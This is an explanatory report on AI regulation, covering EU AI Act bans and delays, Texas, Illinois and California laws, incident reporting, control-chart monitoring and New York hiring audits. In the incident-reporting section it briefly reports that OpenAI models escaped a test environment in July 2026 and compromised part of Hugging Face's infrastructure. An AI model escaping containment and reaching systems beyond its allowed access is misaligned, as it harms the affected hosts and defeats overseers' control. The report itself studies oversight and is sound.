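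The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were late. Companies had expected to prove compliance by following harmonised standards, but the European bodies that write them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Without standards, each provider would have had to work out what the Act's general requirements meant for its product, and might have had to redo the work later. Industry wanted the extra time, as the title of DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) shows.

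In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli disputes part of this account. She points out that standards are voluntary and that a company can show compliance in other ways. But the Act cannot work without national enforcement bodies, so she considers the member states' own delays the bigger factor. If she is right, the governments that approved the postponement had caused much of the problem.

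The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's main defects are in its design, and that the extra time the Omnibus gives will prolong uncertainty without fixing them. The standards are supposed to work across fields as different as health care and policing, so one that suits hospitals may be almost meaningless for the police. Few assessment bodies are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once.

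Events since then support her only in part. The extra time has produced the first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, which came out in October 2026. The others were still in development, with about 14 months left before the duties start to apply. Under the Commission's first plan, the duties would have started after it decided that enough support was ready, with the present dates as the latest possible, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Under the final text, they begin on fixed dates whether or not the standards exist.

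Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of companies, while BEUC feared that the Omnibus would turn simplification into deregulation. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, July 2026) reported a similar split over the EU's wider deregulation drive, which industry found too slow and digital-rights groups thought went too far.

### Are lists too broad or too narrow?

One complaint about lists is that they are too broad when they treat every tool in an area alike. Under Annex III of the EU AI Act, a small firm that ranks applicants for a summer job uses a high-risk system, as does a national bank that ranks applicants for permanent posts. Defenders of the Act can point to its exemption for minor tasks, but systems that profile people don't qualify, which excludes most tools that score people. The exemption mainly covers tools that format, translate or sort documents.

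There is still a good reason for the profiling rule. Automation bias makes it hard to predict how far staff will rely on a score, and a vendor that wants to avoid regulation has a strong incentive to predict that they won't. Lawmakers who trusted vendors and employers to describe actual use accurately could allow a wider exemption. The Omnibus instead narrowed the Act's coverage of products. It narrowed the meaning of "safety component" and moved machinery to separate product rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called proposals of this kind "very dangerous" because existing product laws lack safeguards specific to AI.

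The opposite complaint is that a list can leave out sensitive uses. Annex III covers software that helps private landlords choose tenants only if the software assesses the tenants' creditworthiness. Tools that score applications for public permits or licences are another example. The Omnibus's preamble treats them as outside the high-risk category, even though it says that bias in them can keep some groups from using public services. The European Union responded by letting the tools' providers and deployers process sensitive personal data to check for bias, under strict conditions, but it did not require these checks.

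The Commission can add some of these missing uses. It must review Annex III every year, and it can add a use without new legislation if it is at least as risky as those already listed. But the new use has to belong to one of the eight existing areas. Tenant screening might fit under essential private services. A use outside all eight areas would need ordinary legislation, which took more than three years for the original Act.

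A test of effect avoids this problem because it can cover uses that nobody foresaw, but it leaves more uncertainty about which uses are covered. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the Court of Justice settled whether a credit score could be a decision, even though credit scoring is one of the most familiar cases. South Korea's combined test excludes harmless tools more easily than the EU's list does, but it still misses harmful tools in an unlisted area until the government adds that area.

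In the EU, the AI Act and the GDPR both apply, so Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against some of the tools that Annex III of the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 works best when no human takes part in the decision. If a permit office uses a scoring tool, which Annex III does not list, and a clerk signs off each refusal, an applicant would have to persuade a court that the clerk drew strongly on the score to be protected by Article 22.

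## Uses that are banned or reserved for people

The EU's AI Act allows companies to sell high-risk systems that meet its conditions. It bans a few uses, called prohibited practices, because lawmakers decided that no conditions would be enough. Some laws elsewhere allow AI to help with a decision but require a person to make it.

### The parts of a ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans selling, introducing or using AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Regulators don't have to prove that an employer meant harm or that a worker suffered any. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Each member state appoints the authorities that enforce the ban.

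A definition can narrow a ban as much as an exception can. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from Denmark's agency for digital government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), explains that the ban on inferring emotions applies only when they are inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions, so a haulage firm may use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep. An employer could also use software that guesses employees' moods from the wording of their emails, because text is not biometric data. The agency justifies the ban by saying that AI cannot reliably infer emotions and that using it this way can lead to surveillance and discrimination, but both objections also apply to the email software.

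### The EU's list

The European Commission's original proposal banned four kinds of practice: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, some social scoring, and some live biometric identification by police. The final Act banned eight. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) partly credits campaign groups such as Access Now and EDRi with protecting rights during the negotiations. The table summarises the Act's eight original bans, using the text of Article 5 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

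| Banned practice | What else must be true | Exceptions in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | It distorts their decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | None |
| Exploiting age, disability, or a social or economic situation | It distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | None |
| Scoring people over time on their behaviour or personality | The score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour | None |
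| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Building facial recognition databases from the internet or CCTV | The scraping is untargeted | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Nothing further | Medical or safety reasons |
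| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | The system categorises people individually | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Nothing further | Three purposes, with authorisation |

The ban on manipulation applies to a system that has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company cannot escape it by showing that it meant well. But a regulator has to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm resulted or was likely. If a shopping assistant talks customers into expensive loans, for example, the regulator has to work out what those customers would have done without it. The ban on scraping faces is much easier to apply, because the regulator only has to show that the scraping happened.

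The word "solely" limits the ban on predicting crime, much as it limits Article 22 of the GDPR. Police may not use AI to label someone a likely burglar based solely on age, address and personality, but they may use it to help assess a suspect whom a witness has already placed at the scene.

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, most of the bans rest on the EU's treaty power over the internal market, but the bans on police use of biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction rest on its power over data protection. Because of this different legal basis, the Act's preamble exempts Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice policy, from these police rules. The Act does not apply anywhere in the EU to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

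### When police may use live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police want to find. The Act bans police from using it in public places except for three purposes. They may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in a listed crime, such as murder or rape, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

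Suppose a child disappears near a railway station. The police can use live facial recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it for this purpose. They must already have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and, except in an emergency, registered it in an EU database. They must then ask a court or an independent authority for permission, which must limit when and where they search and whom they look for. In an emergency, they can start at once and ask within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based only on a match.

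These safeguards seriously protect the person on the list, but they protect everyone else at the station less, because the cameras have to scan every face to find that person. National authorities must report on these searches each year and the Commission must publish the totals, so the public should at least learn how often police use the exceptions.

A larger weakness is that the ban covers only *live* identification. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Attending a banned march was a minor offence punishable by a fine, far below the AI Act's four-year threshold, so live identification would have broken the Act's ban. But if police film a crowd and match the faces the next day, the system counts as high-risk rather than prohibited, and the EU has postponed the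 duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. Data protection law still applies in the meantime. Budapest's march went ahead that June, and the police later said they would not act against those who took part.

### The 2026 ban on "nudifier" apps

In late December 2025 the social network X added picture editing to Grok, its AI chatbot, and users made and shared large numbers of sexualised fake images of women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that investigations of X opened almost immediately under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None of the eight bans in Article 5 of the AI Act dealt with such images.

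Lawmakers closed the gap with a ban in the Digital Omnibus. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the law, argued for the ban, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

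The European Union had to write a ban that would stop nudifier apps without outlawing every image generator, since most image generators could produce such pictures if nothing prevented them. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to produce the forbidden material. An app that advertises undressing people in photographs is the obvious example.
- The system can produce such material predictably and repeatedly without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" steps to prevent this and to correct misuse that people report.

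The steps might include removing sexual images from training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output, and giving victims a way to report what others have made. Whether these steps are adequate depends on current industry practice and on whether they demonstrably work. A filter that users can defeat by misspelling a word would presumably fail, because the provider must account for foreseeable ways around its safeguards.

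The rule for deployers is narrower. They break it only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. A magazine that retouches holiday photographs with a badly protected tool does not break the rule, even if the tool's provider does. A deployer also does not break it if the system produces forbidden material by accident.

The Omnibus's preamble lists several things that remain legal: cartoons, nudes that depict nobody identifiable, medical images, and virtual fitting rooms that leave intimate parts covered. Brightening an existing nude photograph is also allowed, but revealing more of the body is not. Where national law permits, companies can test whether their own safeguards stop the production of child abuse images. Otherwise, a successful test attack could be an offence.

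Euronews (2026) reports that women and girls make up 99% of deepfake victims, and that threats to post sexual images without consent are linked to higher odds of self-harm and attempted suicide. It also says the May 2026 political agreement requires companies to build "permanent safety blocks" into their models. The final text requires less, since a provider with reasonable and adequate safeguards can comply even if someone occasionally defeats them.

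AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had asked for such a limit. It warned that the ban could go too far for open-source AI, whose developers release their models for anyone to run or alter, and argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when somebody else gets around them. The final text partly meets this request. It excludes results that need significant technical modification, and which corrections count as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. For example, an open-source developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people delete the old one.

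Companies must now comply without finished guidance. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) notes that the maximum fine already applies.

### Enforcement in the EU

The original bans took effect in February 2025, but the Act's rules on fines did not apply until that August. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, had completed its first inspections by September 2026, covering telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). That was 19 months after the bans took effect, a long wait for a first check on practices that lawmakers considered too dangerous to permit.

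Part of the difficulty is that Article 5 bans such different uses of AI. According to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, supervises the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition. The data protection authority supervises those on crime prediction and biometric categorisation, and the body that administers the courts also has a role. A telemarketer who uses AI to detect anger in employees' voices and to pressure elderly customers would deal with one regulator, while a security firm that sells tools for crime prediction and face scraping would deal with two.

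Regulators have often turned to older laws instead. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR for building a database of billions of faces taken from the internet. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The AI Act's ban on scraping makes it easier to prove that such a database is illegal, but does not help regulators fine a company abroad. Bans may still have some effect without fines, since a company can drop a planned product on its lawyers' advice, but such decisions leave little public evidence.

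### Texas and the proof of intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans some of the same things as the EU, but most of its bans depend on what the developer or deployer intended. It prohibits developing or deploying AI in order to incite self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also prohibits developing or distributing AI with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Its bans on social scoring and some biometric identification apply only to government bodies.

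Grok's picture editing shows how much the EU and Texas bans differ. Under the EU's new ban, a regulator would ask whether Grok could predictably undress people in photographs and whether its safeguards were adequate, regardless of the company's motives. In Texas, the attorney general would have to show that the company's *only* aim was to produce illegal images, which would be nearly impossible because Grok also answers questions, writes computer code and edits ordinary pictures. The Texas ban would cover a small app sold only for undressing people, but not a general chatbot whose users made far more of these images. Users who make such images can face charges under Texas criminal law, but the victim would first have to find out who they are.

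TRAIGA's ban on discrimination also covers only intentional discrimination. Under the law, a worse outcome for one group is not enough by itself to prove intent, so a tool like Smart Check would not break this ban.

The argument for the Texas approach is that developers can't foresee everything their customers will do, and an honest company ought to know that it is legally safe. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, told legislators that the law would reduce legal ambiguity. An earlier bill, modelled partly on the EU's Act and Colorado's first AI law, would have required companies to carry out impact assessments. It failed after industry objected to the burden, so legislators might not have passed any broader law.

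The enforcement rules favour companies too. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed but didn't, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be fixed. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. A repair period makes sense when a company has broken a technical rule by mistake, but it is harder to justify for bans that apply only to intentional wrongdoing. EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, praised the law for addressing concrete harms but wanted individuals to be able to sue.

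### Decisions that a person must make

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, with the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes sessions. The AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations, make treatment decisions on its own or detect a client's emotions, and the therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

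The law probably does not protect someone who describes a panic attack to a general chatbot, as long as the company behind the chatbot does not offer it as therapy. The law also exempts self-help materials, peer support and religious counselling. One risk is that the law drives out products designed for mental health and leaves people with general chatbots that were not designed for it.

Some evidence suggests that a purpose-built tool can help. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults and put the rest on a waiting list. Participants with depression who used Therabot reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, a larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. Because staff supervised the conversations and could step in, the trial supports allowing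 supervised chatbots, which Illinois forbids, but gives little support to unsupervised use. It did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, though for patients who have no access to one, the waiting list may be the realistic comparison.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may do that, after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Software can still approve a treatment within seconds, which benefits patients, and a mistaken approval harms them less than a mistaken refusal.

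SB 1120 depends on the physician reading the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on rejecting more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 should rule out that practice because it requires reviewers to consider each patient's circumstances, but the law sets no minimum time for a review. It also does not cover many employers that pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

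China has proposed requiring human operators to take over AI conversations in some cases where a user seems at risk of self-harm. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, included this requirement in draft measures on human-like AI services, which it published in December 2025 and opened for comment until 25 January 2026. The measures would apply to services for the Chinese public that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as AI companions. Providers would also have to watch for signs of harmful use. Any final version may differ from the draft.

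An Illinois therapist is involved from the start, whereas the Chinese operator would step in only after the software detected a crisis. Limiting human involvement to crises makes it practical to offer the service to millions of people, but a user whose distress the software missed would never reach the operator. The monitoring also reduces privacy, since the provider has to analyse very personal conversations to find the dangerous ones. The same draft would ban content that the authorities consider harmful to national interests, so the monitoring could be used for political censorship as well as safety.

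### Weapons and nuclear launch

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean choosing the area, the time and the type of target, after which the weapon selects and attacks individual targets by itself. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although people often say it does.

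Under the directive, senior officials must review and approve most new autonomous weapons that could use lethal force, once before development begins and again before the military fields them. Some systems need no review, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The exemption for missile defence is sensible because a ship's crew might have only seconds to respond to many missiles at once. The word "appropriate", which Suchman criticised in the Pentagon's AI principles, is more troubling because it lets the department judge its own compliance. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

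The rules on nuclear weapons are more specific. In its defence act of December 2024, Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Neither statement created a penalty. In 2026 the Senate's defence bill addressed both nuclear launch and lethal force. Its provisions are still proposals, but if they become law, a future defence secretary could not remove them by revising a directive.

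### Clear rules, exceptions and useful tools

The case for bans is strongest when the people at risk never get a decision to contest. A job applicant rejected by software can ask for an explanation in some places. But a woman whose neighbour puts her photograph into a nudifier app is not the app's customer and may never learn which app it was. A commuter walking past a police camera does not know whether it is comparing faces. Notices and appeals do little for the woman or the commuter, so the law has to stop the app's provider or the police beforehand.

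Only some of the bans are clear. A company can tell whether it scrapes faces from the internet, but it can't so easily tell whether its sales chatbot "appreciably" impairs customers' ability to make an informed decision. The Commission needed well over 100 pages of guidelines to explain the original eight bans. The nudifier ban clearly covers apps built for that purpose, but whether it covers other systems depends on a judgement about their safeguards.

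Critics who think the exceptions undermine the bans tend to point to the three purposes for which police may use live facial recognition. Those uses at least require a national law, permission from an outside body and published figures. The Act requires none of these for uses excluded on national security grounds, and a government has an incentive to label surveillance as national security when the police could not otherwise carry it out.

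The opposite criticism, that bans block useful tools, is more convincing against Illinois's ban than against the EU's. Few people would object to losing an app that makes fake nude images of strangers, but a supervised therapy chatbot could help patients who have nobody else to talk to. Illinois could allow such chatbots if a licensed therapist monitored them and trials showed that they were safe. It would then have to specify how closely the therapist must monitor them, because a therapist responsible for hundreds of simultaneous conversations could not read them all.

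## Monitoring a permitted system for deviation

Whoever monitors an AI system has to keep records, check samples and decide in advance which results would be worrying. The EU's AI Act makes these tasks legal duties for high-risk systems and divides them between providers, deployers and national authorities. Most of the duties start in December 2027, but the Act does not set a threshold for unacceptable deviation.

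### From impact assessment to incident report

Suppose a city buys a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, requires the city to assess how the tool could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must cover how the city will use the tool, how long and how often it will do so, whom this will affect, what harm those people might suffer, how staff will oversee the tool, and what the city will do if the harm occurs. The city then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If any part of the assessment goes out of date, the city must update it.

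This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a CV-ranking tool does not have to make such an assessment. The current wording of *Article 27* lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessment they may already have to make under the GDPR. An assessment can only list harms that somebody has thought of. Amsterdam's assessment missed the bias that appeared in Smart Check's pilot.

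Once the tool is running, it must automatically record events in logs. The Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a fraud tool, the provider has to decide what to record. A sensible log would contain the date, the software version, the facts about the claimant, the score and the flag. It would not show whether the flag was correct, because an investigator finds that out weeks later and records it in a case file. To calculate an error rate, the city has to match the logs to the case files. It must keep the logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months.

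The provider must also monitor the tool. *Article 72* requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. A provider with fifty cities as customers may notice a pattern that no single city could see. According to *Recital 155* in the Act's preamble, this monitoring is key to dealing with systems that continue to learn after sale. But the provider depends on its customers for much of the data, and the Act requires them to supply it only "where relevant". The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months before the duties start for systems like this one.

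The city's strongest duty comes from *Article 26*, which requires it to suspend use of the tool and inform both the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The city doesn't need proof of harm or the provider's permission. But it judges for itself whether it has such a reason, and it monitors the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider wrote.

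A serious incident sets off further duties under *Article 73*:

| What has happened | Who must act | Who receives the notice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the system may present a risk | Deployer, which also suspends use | Provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay |
| The deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor, and the authority | Immediately |
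| A serious incident, in most cases | Provider | Authority where it happened | 15 days |
| A death | Provider | Authority where it happened | 10 days |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that breaks EU law across several countries | Provider | Authority where it happened | 2 days |
| The authority receives a report | Authority, which takes appropriate measures | European Commission, immediately | 7 days for the measures |

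The provider's time limits are maximums. In most cases, the provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer must report the incident itself.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Because the last category could cover many small cases, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits it to breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The draft also counts indirect harm, such as when a bank refuses a loan because of a wrong score. Under the draft, "immediately"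 means within 24 hours for deployers.

Under this reading, a fraud tool can malfunction without causing a serious incident. A tool that performs worse than described in its technical documentation has malfunctioned, but a few dozen needless investigations would probably not count as large-scale interference with rights. The authority would then hear about them only if the city decided that the tool presented a risk. The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that need no action. But two companies may treat the same problem differently, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified the difficulty of assessing seriousness uniformly as a main weakness of the system.

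After reporting, the provider has to investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as changes that can affect this evaluation. A company that promptly retrains its model to fix the fault might destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

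It is unclear when reporting starts. The unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but its page on *Article 12* lists December 2027 for the logs that a provider would need for its report. A separate reporting duty covers general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. They consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

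### Where to set the alarm

To detect deviation, someone has to choose an expected range, a sample, a threshold and an action. Factories have done this since the 1920s with control charts, which separate ordinary variation from a change that deserves investigation. The same method works for a fraud-detection tool, though the AI Act doesn't require it.

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. In testing, a tool wrongly flagged 4% of valid claims. Each week, the city takes a random sample of 500 claims that staff have confirmed as valid and counts how many the tool flagged. It expects about 20, but chance alone will produce 15 in some weeks and 26 in others. The standard deviation measures the usual size of these swings. For a rate of 4% and a sample of 500, it is

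√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0088, or about 0.9 percentage points.

A common limit is three standard deviations above the expected rate, which here is 4% + 3 × 0.88% ≈ 6.6%, or about 33 claims. If the tool wrongly flags 35 claims one week, the rate is 7% and the city starts a review.

A lower limit would catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms. The table compares three designs for the case where the true error rate jumps to a new level and stays there.

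| Weekly sample and limit | Wrong flags that trigger a review | False alarms while the true rate is 4% | Average wait if it rises to 5% | Average wait if it rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 claims, three standard deviations | 34 | One in about 9 years | 22 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 500 claims, two standard deviations | 29 | One in about 32 weeks | 4 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| 2,000 claims, three standard deviations | 107 | One in about 10 years | 4 weeks | About 1 week |

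If the city receives 10,000 valid claims a week, a rise from 4% to 6% means 200 more people wrongly flagged every week. Under the first design, an average of about 800 extra people would be flagged before the alarm went off. The two-standard-deviation limit cuts that to roughly 330, but staff have to carry out one or two needless reviews a year. That seems a good tradeoff for a benefits office. It would be a worse one for a company that monitors 200 systems, because it would get about six false alarms a week and its staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

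The larger sample does better by almost every measure, but it requires four times as much checking. Staff have to check each claim itself, including those the tool never flagged, because they can't tell from the tool's output whether a claim is valid. Adding a rule that triggers a review after, say, eight weeks in a row above 4% would take less work and help catch a small but lasting rise, which tends to produce such runs.

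An overall error rate can also hide what happens to a minority. Suppose 50 of the 500 sampled claims come from one group, and the tool's error rate for that group doubles to 8%. The overall rate rises only to 4.4%, which will rarely set off the alarm. The city could chart that group separately, but with 50 claims a week the three-standard-deviation limit is about 12%, and the alarm would take ten weeks on average to go off. Small groups need larger samples or a longer wait, and more people are wrongly flagged during that wait.

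Even a well-designed chart detects only change. If the tool keeps wrongly flagging 4% of valid claims, it flags 400 innocent people a week in this example and never sets off the alarm. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether 4% is acceptable. The city also needs a second measure, such as the share of fraud that the tool misses, because a broken tool that flagged nobody would show no errors on this chart.

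A fault in the tool could cause the limit to be crossed, but so could a new benefit or a mistake in the city's data. A monitoring plan should therefore specify who investigates, how long they have, and whether the tool keeps running during the investigation.

### Checks by outsiders

A city or company that monitors itself may miss problems or prefer not to find them, so several governments have turned to reviewers and auditors.

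In China, monitoring starts inside the organisation. Under the 2025 draft of the country's AI ethics review measures, which reached a final trial version in April 2026, companies and universities were to form ethics committees where they could, and were allowed to use an outside ethics service centre. China's general 2023 rules on ethics review in science require committees to recheck approved work, normally at least once every 12 months, or every six months for listed higher-risk work. Committees can suspend or end a project, which is more power than most auditors have. But a yearly check would leave a faulty fraud-detection tool running for months, and members of an internal committee may hesitate to stop their employer's product.

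Two California bills from 2025 relied more on outsiders to monitor AI systems. One of them, SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state approve private bodies to verify the systems. Its first version offered a defence in some injury lawsuits to developers who passed, which would have given them a reason to volunteer. Specialist verifiers could probably keep up with the technology better than a small government office. But if developers choose and pay their verifier, lenient verifiers will attract customers, a problem also seen with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

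AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join, with a way for people to report misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify a bad auditor but does little about an honest auditor who measures the wrong thing. New York City's experience suggests that the second problem is at least as common.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York was the first city to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the guidance page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The penalty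 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares the success rates of different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. U.S. regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination apply.

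Few employers published audits or notices at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

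Those numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. A score meets that test only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As in Colorado, the same software can therefore be covered at one employer and not at another. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no such tool.

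For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of the Fortune 500. The law requires a new audit every year for tools still in use, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024.

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on how much bias the audits revealed. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, while 53% of the audits in the later study had at least one ratio that low. This is partly because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include the audit in the 53%. The later collection was also much larger. Employers did publish some unflattering results, which counts against the suspicion that they released only good news.

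### Who chooses what an audit measures

Supporters expect publication to create accountability, because job seekers can avoid unfair tools and employers will not want to be seen using them. Critics object that firms choose what is measured, and several pieces of the New York evidence support this objection.

Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had employer clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. This can be rational, since a published ratio below 0.8 could help plaintiffs in a larger discrimination lawsuit, while the researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

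Auditors also have some choice in which data they use. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that an audit can exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the exclusion. Auditors can combine several employers' data, so a company may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In one case, according to Gerchick and colleagues, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the audit could not have found bias in the hiring tool.

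Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all of these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined. They consider that unlikely, but the figure would still be 28% if these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. Employers can't force applicants to answer, but auditors could still report how uncertain their results are.

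The city itself made the most consequential choice. For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that half of the 400 applicants in the earlier case are women, and the recruiter reads only the top 40 CVs. If 100 men and 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if 30 of the top 40 are men, women reach the recruiter at a third of the men's rate. Even an accurate audit would miss the discrimination that denied these women a chance at the job.

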